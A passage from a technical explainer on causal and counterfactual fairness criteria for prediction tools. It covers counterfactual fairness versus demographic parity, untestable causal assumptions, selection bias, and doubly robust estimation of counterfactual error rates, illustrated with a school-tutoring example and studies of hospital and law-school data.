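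The researchers had no causal model of the hospital, so they trained a causal variational autoencoder to act as one. Its first neural network takes a patient's record and group and estimates a probability distribution for U, and its second generates features and an outcome from U and a group. Training also pushes U to be independent of group. To create a counterfactual patient, they inferred U, switched the group and generated a new record.

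They then trained the prediction tool to minimise a sum of three terms: its error on real patients, its error on counterfactual patients, and a penalty. For each pair of real and counterfactual patients with the same outcome, the penalty was

λ × (log-odds of the counterfactual patient's predicted risk − log-odds of the real patient's)²

A larger weight λ forces the two predictions closer together. With race as the group, the results were:

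| Penalty weight λ | Long stays, AUROC | Long stays, remaining gap | Deaths, AUROC | Deaths, remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.851 | not measured | 0.893 | not measured |
| 0 | 0.843 | 0.024 | 0.859 | 0.093 |
| 0.1 | 0.844 | 0.001 | 0.820 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.845 | 0.0001 | 0.800 | 0.0004 |
| 10 | 0.843 | 0.00002 | 0.800 | 0.000001 |

The remaining gap is the average penalty per patient before multiplying by λ.

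For long stays, the penalty nearly eliminated the gap with almost no loss of accuracy. Without the penalty (λ = 0), changing a Black patient's race to any other lowered the predicted risk of a long stay, on average, even when the outcome stayed the same. The penalty greatly reduced these differences.

For deaths, AUROC fell from 0.893 to about 0.80. More than a third of that drop occurred even when λ was 0, so the penalty did not cause that part. It probably came from the other changes to training, which included learning from artificial patients and removing race from the inputs.

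One of the race categories was "unknown", and 7.2 per cent of the 3,593 patients in it died, about three times the overall rate. Hospitals may fail to record race when a patient arrives too ill to answer questions, though the experiment did not test this. If so, a model that must ignore the difference between "unknown" and the other categories discards a sign of severe illness, and some of the lost accuracy has little to do with race.

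The autoencoder also supplied the counterfactual patients used to measure the gap. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that a tool that is fair according to their model may be unfair in reality, and they presented the work as a proof of concept. Newer methods, such as Zhou and colleagues' averaging, have proofs about accuracy but still require the counterfactuals as input.

Another problem is that the study's label, Y, is again the outcome after treatment, so a patient saved by intensive care counts as a survivor.

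Suppose that in past data a girl like Nell had a tutor and passed, but as a boy she would have passed without one. Her recorded outcome is now the same in both groups, so the new criterion again requires the same prediction. A tool that does not flag the boy therefore cannot flag her. Because the tutoring worked, it removed the exemption that would have allowed the tool to flag her. To restore that exemption, the analyst would have to replace Y with Y0 and model what would happen to each person without treatment in each group.

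### Whether it reduces to demographic parity

The counterfactually fair tool in the tutoring example flags 75 girls and 75 boys, so it satisfies demographic parity. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) proves that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. If U is independent of group and the prediction depends only on U, the predictions have the same distribution in every group. A tool that violates demographic parity therefore cannot be counterfactually fair in such a setting, and detecting a violation requires only the flags and each student's group.

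Silva accepts this for the simplest causal models, but it can fail if the tool also uses facts that precede group membership and correlate with it.

The dispute is about the converse, Rosenblatt and Witter's further claim that any tool satisfying demographic parity needs only a trivial modification to be counterfactually fair. Their proof uses the tool's own prediction as the background factor. Because the prediction has the same distribution in both groups, the proof can treat it as something that group membership does not affect.

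For example, suppose the school flags the 75 lowest-scoring girls and the 75 highest-scoring boys. This satisfies demographic parity, but a girl with a U of −10 gets a flag that she would not have got as a boy, so the tool is not counterfactually fair under the equation for X. The proof avoids this problem by using a different causal model, in which the lowest-scoring girls would have been the highest-scoring boys. Rosenblatt and Witter's result applies when the analyst is free to choose the model, and they acknowledge that demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once the model is fixed.

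Silva objects that a quantity invented for a proof is not a cause of anything. His own counterexample is a more sensible tool, which standardises each score within its group:

(X − group average) / group standard deviation

If scores are normally distributed in each group, the standardised scores have the same distribution in both, so demographic parity holds. Whether the tool is counterfactually fair depends on the correlation between the scores the same person would have as a girl and as a boy. If the correlation is 1, a girl would have the same standardised score as a boy. If it is 0.5, a girl two standard deviations below the girls' average would be expected to score only one standard deviation below the boys' average as a boy. The correlation cannot be estimated from data because nobody has both scores.

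Silva is right that demographic parity alone is not enough. The equation for Nell's school gives a pupil the same U in either group, which sets the correlation to 1. That assumption makes demographic parity and counterfactual fairness coincide for the standardised score. In simple settings, an auditor can use demographic parity to rule out counterfactual fairness but not to confirm it. Silva would like more methods that report the range of answers the data allow.

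The group criterion that matches counterfactual fairness depends on the setting. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) shows that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity if group affects only the features and how outcomes are recorded, as when police are more likely to detect crimes by one group. It is equivalent to equalized odds when group and outcome both affect who gets into the data, and to calibration when group and features do. All three results assume that group has no effect on the outcome itself, which is false when discrimination causes pupils to fail.

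In May 2026, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues proved in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity among people with the same value of the background factor U, such as ability. The strange tool fails this test because it treats girls and boys with the same U differently. The proof assumes that ability is independent of group and can be worked out from a person's features and group. It also gives the counterfactual person fresh luck instead of her own, so it guarantees only equal distributions of predictions at each level of ability.

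The result leads to a formula for the most accurate fair prediction. The method ranks a student's original prediction among those for students of her own group with the same ability, then gives her the average, across groups, of the predictions at that rank. This is the smallest change that makes the predictions fair, which follows from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. The guaranteed upper bound on unfairness shrinks roughly with the cube root of the sample size, so halving it takes about eight times as much data.

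Generali Lince and colleagues tested their method on records from 163 American law schools, predicting first-year grades for Black and white students. When they estimated ability from an explicit causal model, their method cut unfairness to 0.9 per cent of its original level and raised prediction error by 5.4 per cent. A method that enforced only overall demographic parity raised error by 5.2 per cent but left 8.8 per cent of the unfairness. When they estimated ability with an autoencoder instead, their method left 20 per cent of the unfairness, while the parity method increased unfairness to more than 16 times its original level. The results therefore depend heavily on how ability is estimated, but the theorem takes that estimate as given.

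### Whether group membership can be a cause

All these calculations assume that changing A in an equation has a clear meaning. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, doubt that this is usually true of social categories. An analyst has to decide what changes when a person's race changes, and which imagined worlds are similar enough to ours to count. Anthis and Veitch give the example of Bob, a Black defendant. If Bob were white, his parents or grandparents might also have been white, and he might have grown up in the same neighbourhood or a different one.

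This choice can change the counterfactual score. Suppose teachers' behaviour accounts for four points of the ten-point gap in Nell's school and unequal treatment at home accounts for the other six. Nell's counterfactual score as a boy is 51 if only her teachers' treatment of her changes, and 57 if her treatment at home changes too.

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) raises a deeper objection. It starts with graduate admissions at Berkeley, where 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female applicants were admitted. The gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. The usual causal diagram has arrows from sex to choice of department and from both to admission. It relies on modularity, the assumption that one arrow can change without changing the others or what sex is.

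Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny this, using religion as an analogy. Attending Mass and believing in the resurrection are part of what being Catholic is, not effects of it, and if all Catholics gave them up, the category would have a different meaning. They argue that the expectation that men study mathematics is likewise part of what sex means as a social status. A model that changes sex and then computes its "effects" treats parts of the category as consequences of it. They propose using diagrams of what makes up a category to debate which practices are wrong.

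Pearl answered older doubts by arguing that researchers can reason about causes they cannot manipulate. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) quotes him as holding that variables researchers can manipulate and those they cannot are equally eligible as causes. This does not answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's newer objection, because they agree that practical difficulty is irrelevant. Silva has a better reply, that a concept with many parts can still have effects worth studying, but studying them requires specifying which parts change.

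Another response is to study perceived attributes. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) recounts that Greiner and Rubin proposed in 2011 to treat the perception of race as the cause. A researcher can then send employers identical résumés under different names and compare the replies. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) mentions a worry that this may measure something other than racial discrimination, because it is unclear whether harming someone over a mistaken perception of their race counts as such.

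In practice, the perception approach can detect discrimination by a prediction tool, but not the kind of inherited disadvantage that counterfactual fairness was designed to remove. A tool that does not use names or groups as inputs passes the test automatically, however much earlier discrimination its other inputs reflect. Changing the name on Nell's file, for example, does not change her score of 47. The 2014 proposal by VanderWeele and Robinson, which *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* also describes, may be more useful for detecting inherited disadvantage. They would ask about factors that someone could change, such as education. A school could ask how girls would score if they had received the same teaching as boys.

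Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, argues against an assumption that both sides share, that an effect of race must hold everything else equal. To study how a prosecutor responds to arrest files, a researcher can compare a Black and a white suspect arrested in the same poor neighbourhood, or let neighbourhood vary with race as it does in reality. Both comparisons are causal because both concern how one prosecutor would respond to two possible files. In a reanalysis of a campaign experiment, Leavitt found that Hispanic voters had no detectable preference for a Hispanic candidate with all else equal, but did prefer one when traits associated with ethnicity varied too.

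These effects do not require anyone to imagine the same person in another group. An auditor can easily calculate them for a prediction tool by running it on as many files as necessary. For the tool that flags scores below 50, switching the group on a file and keeping the score changes nothing, so the all-else-equal effect is zero. If scores vary as they do among the school's actual girls and boys, the tool flags 50 per cent of girls and 25 per cent of boys, an effect of 25 percentage points. This is the demographic parity gap, and an auditor can calculate it without assuming what Nell would have scored as a boy.

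## Separating testable from untestable causal assumptions

An auditor can check demographic parity by counting flags, and observational equalized odds by counting flags and recorded outcomes. The causal criteria also depend on unrecorded data. Counterfactual equalized odds requires Y0, principal fairness requires both potential outcomes of the same person, and counterfactual fairness requires a second version of the person's whole record.

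These demands roughly follow what Judea Pearl calls the ladder of causation, whose rungs are seeing, doing and imagining. A school's records show how pupils with tutors fared (seeing). A randomised trial shows how pupils would fare on average if the school gave tutors to all of them or to none (doing). Neither shows how one particular pupil would have fared (imagining). De Lara (2025) points out in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* that no experiment can test most statements of this last kind.

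### What the untreated outcome requires

Mishler and colleagues estimate error rates against Y0 under three assumptions:

- Consistency: Y = D × Y1 + (1 − D) × Y0.
- Positivity: there is some δ above 0 such that P(D = 1 | A, X, S) ≤ 1 − δ for everyone.
- Ignorability: among people with the same A, X and S, Y0 is independent of D.

Consistency fails if Ruth shares her tutor's lessons with Tom and he passes too. His record shows D = 0 and Y = 0, although he would have failed in a school without tutors. In child-welfare data, Coston and colleagues gave all the children in a family the same value of D, which deals with the most obvious spillover, between siblings. Randomising pupils individually does not solve the problem, because tutored and untutored pupils still share a classroom. A district could instead randomly vary the share of tutored pupils across classes and compare the untutored pupils.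 If they fail less often where more of their classmates have tutors, consistency is false.

Positivity is the easiest of the three to check. It fails, for example, if a school gives a tutor to every pupil who failed mathematics the year before. The analyst can check it by estimating each pupil's chance of getting a tutor and looking for chances close to 1. Chances of 0 are a problem only if the analyst also needs Y1. Excluding pupils who were almost certain to get a tutor restores positivity but changes whom the result describes. If the mathematics rule covers a third of the girls in need and a tenth of the boys in need, the error rates for the remaining pupils describe rather different parts of the two groups.

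Ignorability fails when teachers act on information that isn't in the database. For example, 100 pupils might have identical records, but half have trouble at home that only their teachers know about. Without a tutor, 60 per cent of the pupils with trouble at home would fail, compared with 20 per cent of the others.

| | Tutored | Untutored |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble at home | 40 | 10 |
| No trouble at home | 10 | 40 |
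| Would fail without a tutor | 26 | 14 |

The true untreated risk is 40 per cent. The analyst sees that 14 of the 50 untutored pupils failed and, assuming ignorability, estimates the risk for all 100 at 28 per cent. In fact, 26 of the 50 tutored pupils would have failed without tutoring, but the analyst cannot learn this from the records because nobody observed that outcome. The records would be the same if only 14 of the tutored pupils had been at risk, in which case 28 per cent would be right. Coston and colleagues therefore call the assumption untestable.

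Mishler and colleagues add that a short list of characteristics may be enough if the existing tool's flag largely determines the decisions, or if it happens to predict Y0 well. An analyst can check how closely past decisions followed the flag. But if teachers tutored every flagged pupil, positivity fails because no flagged pupil went untreated. Adding more characteristics to X makes ignorability more believable but positivity less likely to hold, because it divides pupils into smaller categories, and in some of those every pupil will have had a tutor.

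### What a trial of the decision secures

If a lottery decides who gets a tutor, D is independent of trouble at home and every pupil in the lottery has some chance of going untutored, so ignorability and positivity both hold. The analyst can then calculate the true positive rate against Y0 directly from the untutored pupils, as P(S = 1 | Y = 1, D = 0, A = a). The analyst can also use the lottery to check older estimates. If 40 per cent of the untutored pupils in the lottery fail, but the records had suggested 28 per cent for similar pupils, ignorability was probably false in the records.

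To avoid assuming ignorability, a study has to randomise the decision itself. The trials in child protection and pretrial courts randomised who saw a risk score, but left the decision to people who might still act on information outside the data. A hotline can hardly randomise its response when a child appears to be in danger, so analysts will have to rely on ignorability in some of the most important settings.

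A lottery also overrides the teachers' choices, which makes those choices harder to audit. In *Counterfactual Realizability*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) describe experiments that first record the decision someone would naturally have made and then randomise what actually happens. If teachers wrote down their choices before the draw, the school would later see Y0 for the chosen pupils who drew no tutor. It could then estimate how often the teachers would have picked pupils in need from each group. Counterfactual equalized odds compares these rates for D.

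### What a perfect trial leaves open

Suppose a large, flawless trial finds that 50 per cent of pupils fail without a tutor and 30 per cent fail with one. Tutoring lowers the failure rate by 20 percentage points, but the share of pupils whom it saves (Y0 = 1 and Y1 = 0) could be much larger than 20 per cent, because the trial cannot tell how many others it harms:

| Share of all pupils | If tutoring harms nobody | If it harms as many as possible |
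|---|---|---|
| Fail only without a tutor (saved) | 20% | 50% |
| Fail only with a tutor (harmed) | 0% | 30% |
| Fail either way | 30% | 0% |
| Pass either way | 50% | 20% |
| Total failing without a tutor | 50% | 50% |
| Total failing with a tutor | 30% | 30% |

Every division between these two columns fits the trial equally well. In general,

max(0, P(Y0 = 1) − P(Y1 = 1)) ≤ P(Y0 = 1, Y1 = 0) ≤ min(P(Y0 = 1), P(Y1 = 0))

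which here gives 20 to 50 per cent. *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) notes that people commonly misunderstand this point and expect a trial to reveal the share who benefit.

Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that if the treatment affects the outcome, no experiment can sample Y0 and Y1 together, whatever the causal graph. They assume that a person can go through a given causal process only once. Even if an antidote could undo a drug, the patient might have developed a tolerance to it, so a second test would in effect involve a different patient. Holland treated the impossibility of seeing both outcomes as a basic fact, while Raghavan and Bareinboim derive it from this assumption.

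In a sequel, *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026) show that combining several experiments does not overcome the limit. If no experiment could sample a quantity even in principle, the causal graph and the results of all possible experiments together do not determine it. An exact answer requires a stronger assumption.

### Assuming that treatment never harms

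The usual stronger assumption is monotonicity, meaning that Y1 ≤ Y0 for everyone. In the tutoring case, this means nobody fails because of a tutor, which rules out every column of the table except the first and fixes the share saved at 20 per cent. More generally, *Personalized Decision Making* (2022) explains that under monotonicity the share who benefit equals the average effect. In its list of candidate experiments, *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) classes this "no harm" condition as an assumption, because no trial can measure the share of people harmed.

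Monotonicity can easily be false. Tutoring may take place during a lesson that the pupil needed more, and detention can cost a defendant a job and lead to a crime. A trial can sometimes show that the assumption is wrong, even when the average effect looks good. Suppose half the pupils in the trial are weak readers and half are strong readers:

| | Fail without a tutor | Fail with a tutor | Range for the share saved |
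|---|---|---|---|
| Weak readers | 90% | 40% | 50% to 60% |
| Strong readers | 10% | 20% | 0% to 10% |
| All pupils | 50% | 30% | 25% to 35% |

Tutoring raises the failure rate of strong readers by ten percentage points, so it must harm at least a tenth of them. Splitting the pupils also narrows the range for all pupils from 20–50 per cent to 25–35 per cent, which rules out the 20 per cent that monotonicity would have given.

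A different check combines the trial with ordinary records. If treatment never harms, every person's recorded outcome lies between Y1 and Y0, so

P(Y1 = 1) ≤ P(Y = 1) ≤ P(Y0 = 1)

When teachers chose who got tutors, the district's failure rate should therefore have been between 30 and 50 per cent. A recorded rate of 55 per cent would mean either that tutoring harmed some pupils or that the pupils in the trial differed from those in the records. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) derives the same inequality for treatments that can only raise the outcome, and gives the same two explanations for a violation.

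Neither check can normally confirm monotonicity. If tutoring harmed one pupil in ten and teachers had assigned tutors to half the pupils without regard to need, the recorded rate would have been 40 per cent, well inside the range. A trial alone can prove that tutoring harmed nobody only in extreme cases, such as when no pupil with a tutor fails.

Imai and Jiang show what the assumption provides for principal fairness. With no backlash people, everyone who would not reoffend after release is safe, so the detention rate among safe people in group a is

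1 − P(D = 0, Y = 0 | A = a) / P(Y0 = 0 | A = a)

Similar formulas give the rates for preventable and dangerous people. The court in the detention table satisfies principal fairness, but wrongly assuming that it has no backlash people would make it look biased. This formula would give 29 and 25 per cent for the two groups, when the true rate is 20 per cent in both.

An auditor who doubts monotonicity can report a range instead, and a better experiment can narrow it. Raghavan and Bareinboim simulated an addiction counselling programme in which the value of counselling depended on both potential outcomes. Data from an ordinary trial and ordinary records put the average benefit between −1.3 and 1.6 on their scale, which was too wide to show whether to offer counselling to everyone. They then simulated an experiment that recorded who would normally have received counselling before randomising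 it. The range became 5.7 to 11.6 for people who would normally have gone without and −2.5 to −0.1 for those who would normally have had it, which showed that the programme should counsel only the first group, although the exact benefit remained unknown.

### Two models, one set of data

The gap is wider for counterfactual fairness. Let X be a test score, measured from the average of group 0, and suppose group 1 averages ten points less. U stands for everything else that affects a pupil's score. It is unrelated to group, and its distribution is symmetric around zero. Two structural models fit these facts:

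Model 1: X = −10A + U

Model 2: X = −10A + (1 − 2A)U

In group 0 both reduce to X = U. In group 1 the first gives −10 + U and the second gives −10 − U. Since U is symmetric, these have the same distribution, so the models agree about the scores in each group. They would agree even if someone could assign babies to groups by lottery and test them years later. But they disagree about what would have happened to a pupil with A = 0 and X = 5:

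| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The pupil's U | 5 | 5 |
| Score in group 1 | −5 | −15 |
| X + 10A, actual group | 5 | 5 |
| X + 10A, if in group 1 | 5 | −5 |

The predictor X + 10A, which adds ten points to every score in group 1, is counterfactually fair in model 1 but unfair in model 2. The reverse is true of (1 − 2A)(X + 10A). A predictor that is fair in both models must treat a pupil five points above the group average exactly like a pupil five points below it, so it cannot tell strong pupils from weak ones.

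Hardly anyone would believe model 2, in which the best pupils in one group would have been the worst in the other. But no data can rule it out, so rejecting it takes judgement. Less extreme alternatives, such as the imperfectly correlated scores that Silva considers, are harder to dismiss. He calls the difference between such a model and one like model 1 "undetectable by experiment".

De Lara gives a medical example with invented data from a randomised trial of doses. Alice took a dose of 4 and had a health score of 5. Increasing the dose from 4 to 6 would raise the average patient's score by 1.9 points. In one model, Alice keeps her rank among patients and would have scored 6.9 on the higher dose. In another, patients who do badly on the lower dose do well on the higher one, and she would have scored 12.6. De Lara regards the choice between such models as arbitrary. No trial can test this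 choice, so De Lara proposes stating it separately from the parts of a model that a trial can test, which lets readers see that a choice was made.

In the paper that introduced counterfactual fairness, Kusner and colleagues gave a similar warning, which Silva quotes. They wrote that "infinitely many structural equations" fit the same data, including experimental data, and that analysts should treat untestable assumptions as conjecture.

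### Experiments on how a decision-maker sees a group

Raghavan and Bareinboim argue that some counterfactuals can be observed. In their example, a college screens applicants for admission with one model and for a scholarship with another. The college wants to know whether an applicant who passed the first screening and failed the second would still have failed the second if the reviewers had thought she belonged to another race. This question involves two versions of the same applicant, but the college can observe the answer by sending the same CV to the two models under different names.

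In 1,000 simulations, the researchers trained such models with a penalty based on ordinary experiments, in which both models saw the same name. Nearly half of the results were still unfair by more than five percentage points. When the penalty used the split-name measurements, the models nearly always met the requirement. The design assumes that race affects the models only through the name, which is plausible for a standardised CV but much less so for an essay or interview.

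The experiment works because admission and scholarship are separate processes, and the applicant goes through each once. A test score comes from a single upbringing, and no child can go through it both as a member of their own group and as a member of another. Both models of the test score define a counterfactual score for every pupil, but no experiment could show which is right. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) draws the same distinction between what a model defines and what an experiment can sample.

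### The causal graph is an assumption too

Models 1 and 2 share a causal graph, in which an arrow runs from group to score and nothing affects both. This graph may also be wrong. Suppose group 1 consists of pupils from poorer homes, and the parents' education explains both the family's income and the whole ten-point gap. Income then has no effect on scores, so a pupil from group 1 would have scored the same with more money and the same parents. The raw score X is therefore counterfactually fair, and adding ten points for group 1 is not. The pupil with A = 0 and X = 5 now has three candidate scores in group 1: 5, −5 and −15.

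Data can refute some graphs, because a graph often implies that two variables are unrelated among people who are alike in certain other respects, which an analyst can check. If only group and score are recorded, the graph with the arrow and the graph with the common cause can both fit any data. An experiment that changed families' incomes could distinguish these two graphs, but not models 1 and 2.

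Learning a causal model from data still requires these choices. In their hospital experiment, Pfohl and colleagues assumed that a patient's record and outcome are unrelated once background factors and group are known. They conceded that their criterion is "only well-defined in the context of the generative model", which may be far from the truth even if it reproduces the data perfectly. A neural network trained on the test scores could have learned either model 1 or model 2. An audit of X + 10A would then show no unfairness or a great deal, depending on which model the network learned.

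### Who gets into the data

Most models used for counterfactual fairness assume that U is unrelated to group. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) point out in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* that this is a strong assumption. If group membership also has no causes, the assumption amounts to ignorability of the group, as though a lottery had assigned it. Had the girls in the data been boys, their average score would then have been the same as that of the actual boys.

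For birth sex in a whole population, that may be nearly true. But datasets usually contain only people who reached some stage, such as applying to law school. Fawkes and colleagues give the example of the 1950s, when most men at college would probably not have been there if they had been born female, and so would have had no college grades for a model to predict.

Selection can distort the counterfactuals even when the equation is right. Suppose model 1 is true, U spreads evenly from −20 to 20 in both groups, and a selective school admits everyone who scores 0 or more:

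| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share admitted | 50% | 25% |
| U among admitted pupils | 0 to 20 | 10 to 20 |
| Scores among admitted pupils | 0 to 20 | 0 to 10 |

The middle pupil in group 1 has a score of 5 and a U of 15, so she would have scored 15 in group 0. An analyst who has only the school's records and assumes that U is unrelated to group will match her with the middle pupil in group 0, who scored 10. The analyst's model misses half of the ten points she lost because of her group, since it does not account for the fact that pupils from her group had to be better to get in.

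Fawkes and colleagues derived a test for this problem. If group really is like a lottery in the whole population, then no model with U unrelated to group can have the right counterfactuals whenever some kind of person x in group a satisfies

P(in the data | X = x, A = a) > P(in the data | A = a) / P(in the data | A = a′)

At the selective school, every pupil in group 1 who scored 5 is in the data, so the left side is 1. The right side is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5, and the test rejects the model.

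The researchers applied the test to the Adult dataset, 48,842 records from the 1994 US census that fairness researchers have often used. The dataset includes everyone in the census who had worked and earned more than $100, and this rule supplies the left side of the test. For women the right side is 0.475, so the test rejects every model of this kind for sex. For two other popular datasets, on law students and German borrowers, the researchers could calculate only the right side because they had no such inclusion rule. Even if a model had passed, that would not have been good evidence for it. They did not apply the test to race because family education and neighbourhood differ by race from birth, and so race cannot be compared to a lottery.

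When the model is wrong in this way, a tool that is counterfactually fair under the model still satisfies demographic parity in the data, but Fawkes and colleagues argue that this finding of fairness has no causal meaning beyond that.

In 2024, Silva agreed with Fawkes and colleagues about selection but disputed one of their examples, an applicant who reaches law school despite a disability that halves her study time. They feared that a model would treat her as an average applicant without the disability. Silva answered that a fair predictor would rank her at least as high as a non-disabled applicant with the same grades, as long as the disability never improves anyone's grades. Both points hold at the selective school. The pupil who scored 5 counts as a 10 and so ranks above a pupil from group 0 who scored 5, but with the right counterfactuals she would count as a 15.

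### The assumptions side by side

The criteria appear here in order of how much they assume, ending with the one that Pfohl and colleagues proposed.

| Criterion | Assumptions | Possible check | What remains untestable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity, observational equalized odds | None about causes | Count flags and recorded outcomes by group | Nothing causal, but Y may hide need |
| Counterfactual equalized odds | Consistency, positivity and ignorability for Y0 | Look for people certain to be treated; vary treatment rates between classes to find spillovers; randomise the decision | Ignorability, if there is no trial |
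| Principal fairness | The same for both Y0 and Y1, plus monotonicity or another link between them | Look for subgroups that treatment makes worse off; compare the recorded rate with the trial's two rates | How Y0 and Y1 go together, even after a perfect trial |
| Counterfactual fairness | A causal graph, usually ignorability of the group, and structural equations | Test the independences that the graph implies; test for selection into the data | How one person's features in two groups go together, even if group could be randomised |
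| Individual equalized counterfactual odds | All of those for counterfactual fairness, plus an equation for the outcome | The same checks | The same, and whether the person's outcome would have differed between groups |

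## Estimating counterfactual error rates and correcting a predictor

If consistency, positivity and ignorability hold for Y0, an analyst can estimate from ordinary records how often a tool misses people who would have a bad outcome without treatment. The records don't include Y0 for treated people, so the analyst uses two models to compensate for the missing values. Mishler and colleagues set out the procedure below and used its results to correct an existing tool.

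### The procedure

1. Split the data at random into two parts. Fit the models in steps 2 and 3 on one part, and carry out steps 4 and 5 on the other. Then swap the parts and average the two results, so that everyone's data count.
2. Using only untreated people, model the untreated risk: μ0 = P(Y = 1 | A, X, S, D = 0).
3. Using everyone, model the chance of treatment, known as the propensity score: π = P(D = 1 | A, X, S).
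4. Give each person in the other part the value φ = μ0 + [(1 − D) / (1 − π)] × (Y − μ0).
5. Compute each group's error rates with φ in place of Y0.

The split matters because a flexible model partly memorises the people it was trained on. Without the split, its predictions would be more accurate for those people than for new ones, making the correction in step 4 too small.

The formula in step 4 starts from the model's prediction, μ0, and corrects it using the prediction's error, Y − μ0. The factor 1 − D removes the correction for treated people, because their recorded outcome is Y1, which doesn't directly measure Y0. Dividing by 1 − π makes each untreated person also represent similar people who were treated. For example, if half of a group of similar pupils had tutors, each pupil without a tutor counts twice.

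Suppose Ruth and Tom both have an estimated untreated risk of 0.6 and an estimated 0.5 chance of having a tutor. Ruth had a tutor, so her φ is 0.6. Tom had none and failed, so his φ is 0.6 + 2 × (1 − 0.6) = 1.4. If he had passed, it would have been 0.6 + 2 × (0 − 0.6) = −0.6. φ can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 because it only has to be right on average. Suppose ten pupils have these same estimates, five of them have tutors, and three of the five without tutors fail. Their φ values add up to 5 × 0.6 + 3 × 1.4 − 2 × 0.6 = 6, so the estimate is that six of the ten would fail without a tutor.

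### Why one wrong model can be enough

The same ten pupils show what happens when a model is wrong:

| Model of untreated risk | Model of treatment | Average φ |
|---|---|---|
| Right (0.6) | Right (0.5) | 0.6 |
| Wrong (0.4) | Right (0.5) | 0.6 |
| Right (0.6) | Wrong (0.75) | 0.6 |
| Wrong (0.4) | Wrong (0.75) | 0.8 |

If the treatment model is right, the untutored pupils have the right weights, and their actual failures make up for the bad predictions. If the outcome model is right, the misses cancel out whatever the weights. Statisticians call such an estimator doubly robust. Writing μ̂0 and π̂ for the two models' estimates, the average error of φ among people with the same A, X and S is

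(μ̂0 − μ0) × (π − π̂) / (1 − π̂)

which is zero if either model is right. When both are slightly wrong, the error is roughly the product of two small numbers. If each model's error shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, the product shrinks with the square root, as fast as the error of a simple average. Many machine-learning methods can manage the slower rate.

This tolerance does not cover a failure of ignorability, such as teachers acting on trouble at home that the records omit. One good model is also not enough to ensure reliable confidence intervals. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025), which develops doubly robust estimators for demographic parity and equal opportunity on the recorded outcome, warns that the fast convergence rate is not guaranteed if one of the two models stays wrong as the data grow. An estimate can then approach the right answer while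 its usual confidence interval is misleading.

### From φ to error rates

For group a, adding up over its members,

cFPR = sum of S × (1 − φ) / sum of (1 − φ)

cFNR = sum of (1 − S) × φ / sum of φ

As in cTPR, the c marks a rate measured against Y0.

Suppose the tool flagged the ten pupils above but not the other ten in the group. None of those other ten had a tutor, and two of them failed. For them, π is 0 and φ equals Y, so their φ values add up to 2. The cFNR is therefore 2 / (6 + 2) = 25 per cent and the cFPR is 4 / (4 + 8) = 33 per cent.

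Two shortcuts are common. One scores the tool against the recorded outcomes of all 20 pupils, and the other against the outcomes of the 15 untutored pupils only. If tutoring always works, they give:

| Method | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes, everyone | 2/5 = 40% | 7/15 = 47% |
| Recorded outcomes, untreated only | 2/5 = 40% | 2/10 = 20% |
| Doubly robust | 2/8 = 25% | 4/12 = 33% |

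The first shortcut counts three rescued pupils as false alarms. The second uses the right outcome for each pupil, but it drops half of the flagged pupils and none of the others, which distorts the mix. Coston and colleagues give a child-welfare example of the second problem. Calls about someone with a history of abuse are more likely to lead to an investigation and come with more information, so a tool may rank them more accurately than the screened-out calls.

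In 2020, Coston and colleagues compared the three methods on 100,000 simulated people whose Y0 they knew, and the doubly robust curves came closest to the truth. Scoring against recorded outcomes made the worse model look better. The simulation favored the doubly robust method because both of the models that method uses had the correct form.

Wastvedt and colleagues prefer a simpler estimator, which drops the outcome model and counts each untreated person 1 / (1 − π) times. It cannot produce an error rate below 0 or above 1, which the doubly robust formula sometimes does. They argue that in medicine the reasons for a treatment are often well known, while outcomes are hard to model. But without an outcome model, the estimator cannot correct for errors in the treatment model. If π were wrongly estimated as 0.75 instead of 0.5 for the ten flagged pupils, the estimator would give a false negative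 rate of 14 per cent and a false positive rate of 50 per cent. The doubly robust estimates would not change as long as the outcome model was right.

### Correcting the tool with a linear program

A linear program finds the values that minimise a weighted sum, subject to limits that are also weighted sums. Hardt and colleagues had used one to equalise error rates on the recorded outcome, and Mishler and colleagues adapted it to Y0. The tool itself stays as it is. The program changes some of its flags at random, using two probabilities for each group: k, the chance that a flagged person keeps the flag, and m, the chance that an unflagged person gets one. The group's new rates are

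new cTPR = k × cTPR + m × (1 − cTPR)

new cFPR = k × cFPR + m × (1 − cFPR)

The user sets the largest acceptable gap between groups in each rate and a weight for each kind of error. The program then finds the values of k and m that minimize the total weighted error while keeping the gaps within those limits.

In the tutoring example with q = 0.5, the cTPR is 0.59 for the minority and 0.66 for the majority, and the cFPR is 0.1 for both. Suppose the district wants no gap at all and counts both kinds of error equally. The cheapest solution leaves the minority's flags alone and brings the majority to the minority's rates:

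0.66k + 0.34m = 0.59

0.10k + 0.90m = 0.10

This gives k = 0.8875 and m = 0.0125, so the majority keeps 88.75 per cent of its flags, and 1.25 per cent of its unflagged students are flagged at random.

| Per 1,000 majority students | In need | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged before | 132 | 80 |
| Flags removed | 14.85 | 9 |
| Flags added | 0.85 | 9 |
| Flagged after | 118 | 80 |

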